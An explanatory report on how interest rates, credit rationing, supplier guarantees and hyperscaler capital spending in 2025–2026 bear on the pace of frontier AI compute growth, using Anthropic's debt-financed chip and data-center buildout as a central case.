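# How credit conditions and the cost of capital affect the pace of frontier AI

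## How frontier AI is paid for and what capital costs

Frontier AI refers to the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training requires an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, and labs have improved their models largely by paying for more calculation, or compute, each year. Compute needs specialized chips in large data centers, and someone has to pay for both long before they bring in revenue. Investors provide this money, called capital, and expect to get more back later. The return they require and the amount they are willing to invest may therefore affect how fast AI advances, though analysts disagree about how strong that effect is.

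### From a dollar of funding to a better model

Most of the money goes first into buildings and machines. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that a 200-megawatt training campus costs roughly $8.2 billion. Such a campus draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The chips, servers and networking account for $5.6 billion of the cost, the building for $2.2 billion, and substations and grid connections for about $0.4 billion. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex.

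The first step tends to be the slowest. Grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Construction commonly takes another year or two, though developers overlap the two stages where they can. Chips are ordered months ahead and go in last, and technicians need weeks or months to install and test them. Any of these steps can run late. Microsoft had projected $50 billion of capex for the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion. One of its executives attributed the difference to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

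Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that customers were taking up new AI capacity almost as fast as the company installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He had an incentive to say so because he had to justify the company's budget, but a 39.3% rise in sales at Amazon's cloud unit gives the claim some support.

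A lab divides its computing time between serving users and developing the next model. Researchers run many small experiments, then commit a large block of chips to one training run, which typically lasts a few months. Refining and testing the model before release takes some months more. Labs seldom publish these timings, so they are rough estimates. On these figures, money spent on a new site may take three years or more to affect a released model, while money spent renting chips already in operation may take less than a year.

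AI progress depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as computing power. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and researchers keep improving it. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab with twice the chips, and methods that need half the computing for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Labs can also improve a finished model's answers through inference scaling, which means using more computing, and paying for it, each time someone uses the model.

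### Who spends the money and where they get it

Labs without a rich parent company mostly rent their computing power. Their main suppliers are the hyperscalers, technology companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind) and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips they have usually bought with borrowed money. To get a large block of capacity, a lab often has to sign a fixed compute commitment, a contract to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

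All these companies can draw on three sources of money: operating cash, new shares and debt. Operating cash is what remains of customers' payments after running costs, and managers can spend it without outside approval. A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. Borrowing doesn't reduce their stake, but the company must repay the debt with interest by a set date.

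Companies have very uneven access to these three sources of funding. Hyperscalers have large profits from older businesses such as search, advertising or office software. OpenAI still loses money, depends heavily on investors who buy its shares and accept losses for now, and could not easily borrow on the scale it needs. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public credit rating, and that neither could support large infrastructure loans alone. They instead rent chips from hyperscalers with strong ratings, and so in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

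Hyperscalers no longer own everything they use. Meta initially owned all of its Hyperion project, an investment of around $30 billion in about 2 gigawatts of capacity, then sold an 80% stake. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' additional computing needs will require roughly $2.9 trillion over 2025 to 2028, more than half of it from outside capital. About 40% of the total would be debt, including some $800 billion of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks.

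Lenders have mostly financed the buildings, while hyperscalers have tended to buy the chips with their own money. As a result, debt often covers 70 to 80% of the cost of the physical sites, well above the 40% average. A credit shortage would therefore affect construction and power equipment before hyperscalers' chip orders. Neoclouds are in a weaker position because they borrow against the chips themselves. AI chips lose their value as better ones come out, much sooner than aircraft, which a lender can repossess and lease to another airline for years.

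### The turn to outside money in 2026

The clearest sign of the change is free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, sell shares or borrow. The Ukrainian finance site Finance.ua, summarizing the *Financial Times*, reports that the combined capex of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet was $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The individual companies' figures add up to nearly the same totals.

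| Billions of dollars | Capex, Q3 2025 | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 34.2 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | about 19.4 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | about 112.5 | 207.3 | −26.1 |

Meta's 2026 figures come from its own results (Meta, 2026). Its 2025 capex is calculated from the 80% growth rate in *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (finanzen.at, 2026), an investor column and a weaker source. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's figures from the company's results, and CNA reports Microsoft's.

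Amazon's capex for the third quarter of 2026 can be calculated from its reported cash flows. For the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, which implies $210.7 billion of net purchases of property and equipment. Its release for the previous quarter (Amazon, 2026) gave $161.4 billion and minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, which implies $169.0 billion. The $41.7 billion difference is the increase in quarterly capex from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) gives $34.2 billion for the earlier quarter, so the later one comes to about $75.9 billion, which matches the figure in the table within rounding.

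Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about minus $45 billion, compared with $36.4 billion a year earlier. (Finance.ua reports minus $45.2 billion; the individual company figures add up to minus $44.7 billion.) Microsoft was the exception, partly because late deliveries held down its spending.

Alphabet's quarterly shortfall is partly misleading. Its operating cash flow fell 13% even though operating income rose 30%, and Rijo traces most of the gap to working capital, the cash tied up in inventory, unpaid invoices and similar items. That swing came to $21.2 billion, more than twice the quarter's shortfall, and some of it may reverse. But Alphabet's capex for the first nine months of 2026, about $132 billion, also exceeded its operating cash of $127.1 billion, so the shortfall isn't limited to one quarter. Amazon's twelve-month figure, which evens out the holiday season,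 also shows a shortfall.

Amazon's capex grew much faster than its operating cash flow, but that cash flow still grew 29% over the year, so none of this means that the older businesses are failing. Only part of the $207 billion pays for frontier models. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and much of the computing that the four companies buy serves ordinary cloud customers or people using existing models.

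The companies have filled the gap with outside money. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, over four times the quarter's negative free cash flow. It also bought back no shares, though it had been doing so a year earlier. Halting buybacks, in which a company returns cash to its owners by purchasing its own stock, frees money for data centers. Meta's statement of its payments to shareholders lists $1.36 billion of dividends and no buybacks. Microsoft could still afford both dividends and buybacks, which returned $10.2 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

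The hyperscalers have some room to spend more by drawing on savings and cutting share buybacks. Meta held $82.45 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. But a company that has already stopped its buybacks can't free up more money that way, and spending plans are still growing. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capex plans of these four companies and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, at as much as $828 billion.

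*微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that about 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived assets such as chips, up from half the year before. Chips start earning sooner than buildings, but they also need replacing sooner, so a company that wants to keep its capacity up to date has to fund replacements within a few years.

### What capital costs

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for funding a project. For a project with both kinds of funding it is a weighted average:

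cost of capital = (share of equity × return that shareholders require) + (share of debt × interest rate)

Suppose shareholders provide 60% of the money for a data center and want a 12% annual return, and lenders provide the other 40% at 7% interest. The cost of capital is then 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 7%, or 10%, before any tax relief on the interest. The project is worth funding only if the company expects it to earn more than 10% a year. Shareholders ask for more than lenders because they are paid last if the project fails. Cash from the company's operations also has a cost, because the company could have paid it out to its owners or invested it elsewhere.

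The interest rate on a company's debt is the yield on government bonds of the same length, which are nearly riskless, plus a credit spread, the extra yield the company pays because it might default. If the government pays 4.5% and a data center's owner pays 7%, the spread is 2.5 percentage points. Spreads differ widely between companies. In October 2026, insurance against a default by Microsoft still cost the least among the largest technology companies, even as spreads widened across much of the AI sector, according to CNA.

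News about interest rates is usually about the policy rate, the short-term rate that a central bank sets. In the United States, this is the Federal Reserve's target range for overnight loans between banks. The policy rate quickly affects floating-rate loans, whose interest resets every few months. It has a weaker effect on the yield of a fifteen-year bond, which depends on what investors expect over fifteen years, including inflation and government borrowing. A data center developer's borrowing costs can therefore rise while the Federal Reserve is cutting its rate, because long-term yields or the spread have risen.

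A weak borrower can narrow its spread with a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to cover some of its payments if it defaults. For example, a hyperscaler might promise a neocloud's lenders that it will take over the rent on a building if the neocloud stops paying. The lenders then judge the loan mainly by the hyperscaler's finances. The backstop transfers the risk to the company that made the promise but doesn't eliminate it. Lenders and rating agencies count such promises against that company, which limits how many it can make.

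### The price of money and the amount on offer

Capital is often available to anyone willing to pay the price, as we have assumed so far. When lenders charge 9% instead of 7%, the borrower pays more, drops its least profitable projects and goes ahead with the rest. A lab that expects very high returns from a better model would hardly change its plans.

Lenders sometimes refuse to lend more to a borrower or a sector even at a higher interest rate, which economists call credit rationing. A higher rate makes default more likely because the borrower has more to pay, and it drives away cautious borrowers while those making long-shot bets stay. Banks, insurers and pension funds also cap how much they will lend to any one company or industry, so a fund that has reached its cap for data centers will turn down even a good project. Raising money by selling shares can fail in a similar way, when investors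 would buy a large issue only at a price so low that the existing owners prefer to cancel it.

The price of credit and the amount available affect AI in very different ways. When the price changes, the effect depends on how much of the cost of compute is interest and how profitable companies expect that compute to be. When lenders offer less, a company may have to stop construction even if it expects high profits and would gladly pay a higher rate. A cut in the policy rate would lower the price of credit but might do little to increase the amount available. A backstop from a stronger company could reopen lending even if rates stayed the same.

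It is hard to tell high borrowing costs from rationing, because spreads usually widen at the same time as lenders pull back, so prices alone reveal little. Better evidence of rationing comes from loans that lenders reduce or withdraw, borrowers that offer more interest and still fail to raise the money, and lenders that insist on a backstop whatever the interest rate. Financing may also not be the constraint, because a company with plenty of cash still has to wait for chips or a grid connection.

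These possibilities lead to three views. The first is that physical supply sets the pace, so more expensive or scarcer capital would make little difference as long as chips, power and construction remain the tighter limit. The second is that investors cannot or will not fund the growth that companies have planned, so progress will slow for lack of money even where equipment is available. The third is that a financial shock would push out the weaker labs and neoclouds while the richest companies kept building, which would change who develops frontier AI more than how fast it advances.

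## The view that physical supply, not finance, sets the pace

If physical supply sets the pace, a lab with good prospects can raise the capital it needs, and a higher interest rate makes a data center more expensive without much delaying its opening.

The best evidence for this view comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, which has no rich parent company. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in American data centers, which it would build with a startup called Fluidstack. Its revenue was then running at under $9 billion a year, so the plan would have cost more than five years of revenue at that rate. Yet by August 2026, Epoch AI could trace $49.7 billion of debt for the buildout, including $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings. It concluded that finance is unlikely to be the limit on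 frontier compute, at least in the near term.

### Borrowing to buy the chips

Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google develops with the semiconductor company Broadcom. A separate company took out the loans, bought the chips, and rents them to Anthropic.

Quartz (2026) reports that a unit of Apollo, a large investment firm, set up this company, a special purpose vehicle that exists only for the transaction. It borrows from investors, adds some equity, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. The racks serve as collateral if the payments stop. Lenders can therefore assess one lease and one set of machines, although they still have to judge whether Anthropic will pay.

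The lenders release the money in stages as more racks arrive. Epoch AI expects about 16 releases over a little more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. This keeps the outstanding debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment that lenders could sell. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, describes the capital as committed over a schedule of several years. Lenders who have already committed can't normally withdraw just because markets have worsened, so a credit squeeze would mostly hit later projects.

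The debt has three layers, which lenders call tranches.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes and investors in asset-backed credit bought the A2 notes, according to The Paypers. Broadcom provided none of the $30 billion for these notes but promised to cover losses on them, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

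If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease itself or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom pays what they are still owed. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed $25 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders, and the used racks sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive all $15 billion and another $10 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders would get nothing, and they asked for 8.5% because of that risk.

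The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B shows roughly how much the backstop lowers the interest rate. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit because A2 lenders are also repaid earlier and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. On $24 billion, the backstop would save at most $660 million a year in interest.

Broadcom makes this promise because it sells more chips when its customers can borrow. Lenders accept it because Broadcom has a longer history and more varied sources of income than Anthropic. The deal's B layer is more relevant to the supply-side argument because it shows that some investors would lend billions against Anthropic's payments and the resale value of its chips without a guarantor.

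### Borrowing to build the data centers

The chips also need buildings with power. Five project companies borrowed to construct these buildings at sites with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of critical IT load, the power available to the computers themselves.

| Project | Sponsor | Critical IT load | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion |
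| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion |

In each case a developer contributes a site with permits and access to power. The project company borrows, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Investors agreed to lend before construction began, relying on rent that would start only when the buildings were ready.

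Fluidstack was a risky tenant for lenders to rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (2025) cites a Forbes report that Fluidstack had raised only about $25 million, although it had reportedly secured a credit line of more than $10 billion. Google, which gains when customers use more TPUs, therefore promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. At Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the developer.

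At Lake Mariner, Google's promise takes effect only when the lease for a building begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. They charge 7.75% interest, compared with 5.75% on the A2 chip notes. Epoch AI suggests that the Lake Mariner rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

### Why more money might not buy faster growth

This view holds that lenders are willing to fund AI, but that the things they pay for take years to produce, so extra money can't speed up growth by much.

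Chip supply could set the pace when manufacturers have already sold everything they can make. A lab that raises another $10 billion can then get more chips only by outbidding another buyer, which may raise the price but doesn't increase the total number of chips. If one buyer loses its funding, the next in the queue takes its chips. If several drop out, the manufacturer can cut its price and still sell its whole output, so funding would have to fall a long way before it reduced the amount of computing in use.

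In an earlier analysis using figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each kind of expansion, from the decision to invest until the capacity or model is in use.

| Main constraint | Size of the lab's compute investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting AI chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
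| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The largest projects take longest because they run into limits further back in the supply chain. A lab can rent a few thousand existing chips, but tens of millions may require new factories, whose machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

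The table omits memory, which can also limit supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. New memory plants, like processor plants, take years to build. The processors can't work without this memory, so a shortage of either limits the number of working systems.

Delivery dates in the 2026 contracts fit this view. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter, capefearadvisors notes that a July TeraWulf filing records a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's late deliveries in the third quarter are more direct evidence of a shortage, since Microsoft had the money. The TeraWulf dates are weaker evidence because large buildings take a long time even when materials are plentiful, and the customer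 may have wanted its capacity in stages.

Evidence from before 2026 shows more clearly that chips were scarce. In September 2025 a chip financier said that large orders required months of planning with manufacturers (Jacobs, 2025, *OpenAI taps Broadcom in $10 billion AI chip deal*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also blamed hardware shortages for delays in releasing GPT-4.5 that February.

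But spending more can sometimes speed up construction. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI lists both as reasons it may have overestimated the slowdown. Its estimates of the effect are also inconsistent. It mostly gives a year of extra lead time per tenfold increase, but when discussing its uncertainty it starts from eight months and says four is plausible.

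A deeper problem with using the lead-time analysis to dismiss finance is that the analysis depends on investors' caution as well as physical delays. Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would slow because investors, unsure of their returns, would expand in steps and wait to see how each step paid off, and that longer lead times would make them wait longer. An investor willing to commit before seeing the results could avoid part of that delay. The Anthropic loans suggest that many investors were willing, so the 2026 study weakens the case for the mechanism behind the earlier forecast. The rapid rise in the hyperscalers' capex also suggests this willingness, though some of the rise may reflect higher prices rather than more computing.

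The supply of chip factories and grid connections is largely settled for the next year, but supply five years from now depends on orders that companies place today, and they place fewer when they expect less funding. A credit squeeze in 2026 might therefore hardly affect the compute available in 2027 but still reduce what is available in 2030.

### How much the Anthropic case can prove

Anthropic was an unusually attractive borrower. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Apollo (2026) and its partners announced the chip deal, which accounts for 69% of the debt in the study, on June 9, after that jump. Epoch AI describes much of the financing as having come together before the jump. Negotiations probably did begin earlier, but by the time of the announcement Anthropic had five times the revenue, so the deal is a weaker test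 of lenders' willingness than Epoch AI's description suggests. The data center loans are better evidence that lenders would fund a smaller Anthropic, although Google supported those loans.

A case study of a funded buildout can't show how many others failed to get funding. Labs that were growing more slowly, or had no supplier willing to back them, may have received much worse terms or no offers.

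Dependence on guarantors is a more serious weakness. Only $4.5 billion of the $49.7 billion, about 9%, came without support from Broadcom or Google. Apollo, Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone, which joined Apollo in funding the chips, presented the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first gigawatt or so was $29 billion. At the same ratio, 20 gigawatts would require guarantees of up to $580 billion. Broadcom's market value was about $1.6 trillion in October, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*. The guarantees would never all be at their maximum at once, since each shrinks as the lab pays its rent, and Epoch AI expects later deals to become easier as lenders see payments arrive. Even so, Broadcom probably couldn't repeat the first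 deal twenty times on the same terms. According to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), the rating agency Moody's calls Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but says that several such transactions in a short period would increase its risk.

Broadcom is also becoming a lender to Anthropic. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* describes a facility that could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion, five-year commitment to lease TPUs. Anthropic can pay some of its rent by giving Broadcom notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement, and that the interest is added to the debt each quarter.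 If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose money on both its loans and its guarantees, and it would lose the customer it expects to be its largest for computing in 2027.

Such generous supplier credit is hard to reconcile with the idea that only chips are in short supply. A seller would have little reason to lend if all its customers were waiting to pay cash. One explanation is that outside lenders wouldn't provide enough credit on terms Anthropic could accept. Another is competition between suppliers. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet heavily and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit." Both explanations may be true, and competition between suppliers is compatible with the supply-side view.

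Epoch AI published its study before credit conditions tightened in the autumn. Nine days later, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that Broadcom was in talks for an even larger loan. Broadcom signed a $63 billion deal in late October, although banks had hesitated despite its guarantee. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth," according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. Tan has an interest in saying so because Broadcom sells the chips, but the terms partly support him. Broadcom guaranteed about 69% of the debt, down from 87% in June, and the part it did not guarantee grew from $4.5 billion to at least $18 billion. However, Blackstone was expected to fund only half of that riskier part, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the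 Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

### What would refute the view

The clearest refutation of this view would be a site that had power, permits, available chips and a lab ready to rent the finished capacity, but wasn't built because nobody would fund it. If the site had no grid connection, it would be waiting for power, and if no lab wanted to rent it, the lack of funding might only reflect weak demand.

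One such site wouldn't be enough to refute the view, since total computing capacity would hardly change if another company took over its chips and power connection. The view would be hard to defend if there were many such sites at once and chip makers couldn't sell their stock even after cutting prices.

Supplier credit could hide a shortage of outside finance for a while, because Broadcom or Nvidia could maintain sales by lending more as outside investors withdrew. A rise in the share of chip purchases that suppliers finance or guarantee would be an early sign that money was becoming a tighter limit than physical supply, particularly if delivery times were getting shorter while labs still wanted more computing power.

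## The view that investors cannot fund the planned growth

Some investors think AI companies will run out of willing lenders before they run out of chips or power. Diameter Capital Partners, a debt investor, visited the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026 and wondered afterward whether the technology industry was "too complacent." Its managing partners wrote to their investors that the industry believed there "was unlimited debt capital available to finance a $5.5 trillion build out," according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*.

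Many data center loans depend on a guarantee from one of a few financially strong companies. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, told clients that finding such a guarantor might soon be easier than "finding the actual buyers willing to absorb more of the risk." Citadel doesn't predict an imminent credit crunch. NDTV Profit reports that Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks rising borrowing costs and weak cash flow could end the investment cycle much earlier than most people expect.

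Diameter also doubts that all the business models are sound, but the argument about capital doesn't depend on that, because even good projects could go unfunded if there were too many at once. Diameter has an interest in promoting this view, since a lender can charge more when borrowers think money is scarce.

### Capital need against capital supply

The simplest version of the argument is that AI spending grows exponentially while the pool of capital grows much more slowly. Capex at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta is on track to reach about $740 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than in 2025. If it doubled every year after that, it would reach $5.9 trillion in 2029, nearly a fifth of current annual US GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion.

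Forecasters don't expect that. NDTV Profit gives a figure of more than $1.04 trillion for the four companies in 2027, which implies growth of about 40%. The table compares annual doubling with 40% growth through 2029. The four companies generated about $181 billion of operating cash in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $720 billion a year, and the table shows this growing at an illustrative 20% a year. Amazon's operating cash flow recently grew faster than that, while Alphabet's fell.

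| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex if it doubles yearly | 740 | 1,480 | 2,960 | 5,920 |
| Capex if it grows 40% a year | 740 | 1,040 | 1,460 | 2,040 |
| Operating cash | 720 | 870 | 1,040 | 1,250 |
| Outside money needed, doubling | 20 | 610 | 1,920 | 4,670 |
| Outside money needed, 40% growth | 20 | 170 | 420 | 790 |

The bond market gives a sense of how much investors could provide. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports the Federal Reserve's finding that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026. Such borrowing made up nearly a third of the investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) issued by nonfinancial companies. If all $680 billion was investment grade, nonfinancial companies issued about $2.2 trillion of such debt in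 total. If some of it was rated lower, the total was smaller. With annual doubling, the four hyperscalers alone would need more than twice $2.2 trillion in outside funding in 2029.

Investors couldn't fund annual doubling, but slower growth looks affordable for these four companies. Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of 2026. Suppose the four hyperscalers owed all of it and borrowed the whole shortfall in the table. With 40% growth, they would owe about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2029, or 1.7 times that year's operating cash. Many companies with investment-grade ratings have a ratio that high. With annual doubling, the four would owe $8 trillion, more than six times their operating cash.

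This unused borrowing capacity is the best argument against this view, but it depends on the older businesses staying healthy. NDTV Profit reports that growth in Alphabet's search revenue slowed from 19% in the March quarter to 12% in the September quarter, and that Amazon's online store sales grew only 2%. If operating cash grew 10% a year instead of 20%, debt in the slower case would reach 2.8 times operating cash. The calculation also leaves out dividends, interest, rent, and borrowing by OpenAI, Anthropic and the neoclouds.

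Past booms suggest that an economy can fund spending on this scale for a while. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, put the data center buildout at less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP (The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026)). Apollo arranges AI loans, so it benefits if the comparison reassures investors. At 40% growth, the four companies' capex in 2029 would be about 6.5% of today's GDP, close to the housing peak. The housing boom also ended in a crash, which makes it a poor argument for investing that much.

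The forecast for 2027 could prove too low. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers would spend more than $525 billion in 2026, and they are on course to spend about $200 billion more than that. But few people project that spending will come close to doubling every year. If it did double, the four companies would spend about $11 trillion in total from 2026 to 2029, whereas the consulting firm McKinsey projects that data centers will require nearly $7 trillion by 2030.

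The fall in growth from 80% to 40% matters for the pace of AI even if every company gets the money it asks for, because compute would grow more slowly unless chips became cheaper or more efficient at a faster rate. The forecast doesn't show why growth falls. Companies might be planning around what investors will fund, or around how many chips and power connections they can get.

### Limits on lending to one company or sector

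Lenders cap their exposure to any one company or industry (the amount they have at stake), so they can reach their limit on AI debt well before they run out of money. An insurer with $100 billion of assets and a 1% cap on any single company, for example, can take on $1 billion of risk that depends on Broadcom. If it already owns $700 million of Broadcom's bonds and counts guaranteed loans toward the cap, it can put only $300 million into a chip loan that Broadcom guarantees. It has to refuse the rest even if it considers the loan safe and the interest generous. A guarantee therefore makes a weak borrower acceptable to lenders but uses up part of their limit for the guarantor, which is the problem Citadel describes.

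A senior lender at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was approaching the limit of what it could lend to the sector. The bank can make room by selling loans or paying another investor to take on the risk, but that can take five months. Bloomberg also cites a survey by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson in which, months earlier, some insurers had indicated that they were near or at their limits for data centers.

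The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, computing finance vehicles, private credit and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total overstates their lending for AI, since utilities and technology firms also borrow for many other reasons. But it shows how a bank could reach its limit through several kinds of borrower that all depend on the AI boom.

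Private credit funds can take some of the debt, but they are small compared with the need. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risk, estimated that private credit worldwide totaled $1.5 trillion to $2.0 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects these funds to lend roughly $800 billion for AI by 2028, which would equal 40 to 53% of that total. The funds are growing, but they also lend to thousands of ordinary companies and would be reluctant to put so much into one industry.

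Borrowers can partly get around the caps by finding new lenders. Hyperscalers issued just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a study by BIS, an organization of central banks. They had raised more than $300 billion in nine currencies in 2026 when Business Standard published *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. The two counts may not cover the same companies, but investors clearly bought far more of these bonds in 2026 than in 2025.

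Demand for bonds from the strongest borrowers was high. When Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds in June, investors ordered 3.4 times as many as it was offering, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). Investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, so the ratio exaggerates how much more Nvidia could have sold.

Companies that borrow in new markets can reach investors' exposure limits there too. Hyperscalers already account for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a report on the European Central Bank's financial stability review. Investors can raise their own limits, but they are more likely to do so after a run of good results than when many of them are worried about the same companies.

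### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion estimate

Much of what the large companies have promised to pay doesn't appear as debt. In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Federal Reserve examined Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It found more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, according to The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026).

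Take-or-pay contracts include fixed commitments to buy compute or energy. Under a residual value guarantee, a company promises to make up the difference if a building or a batch of chips later sells for less than an agreed price. American accounting rules generally keep a lease off the balance sheet until the building or equipment is ready to use.

These promises let strong companies support weaker ones without adding to their own reported debt. The Federal Reserve noted that the big companies could absorb losses in a downturn and so protect other lenders, but also that their exposure "may be substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities." This weakens the argument that their unused borrowing capacity can fund the planned growth, because a company that has to honor its guarantees has less cash to repay new loans.

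The $3 trillion, though, is a "potential maximum nominal value," in Barr's words, rather than a measure of debt. The companies would owe the full amount on their guarantees only if the assets became worthless, and most of the rent falls due over many years. A lease that costs $100 billion in equal payments over 15 years has a present value of about $65 billion at a 6% interest rate. The National Law Review's *Big Tech's AI Commitments* discusses a similar count by the Wall Street Journal and adds that companies can cancel some contracts before paying.

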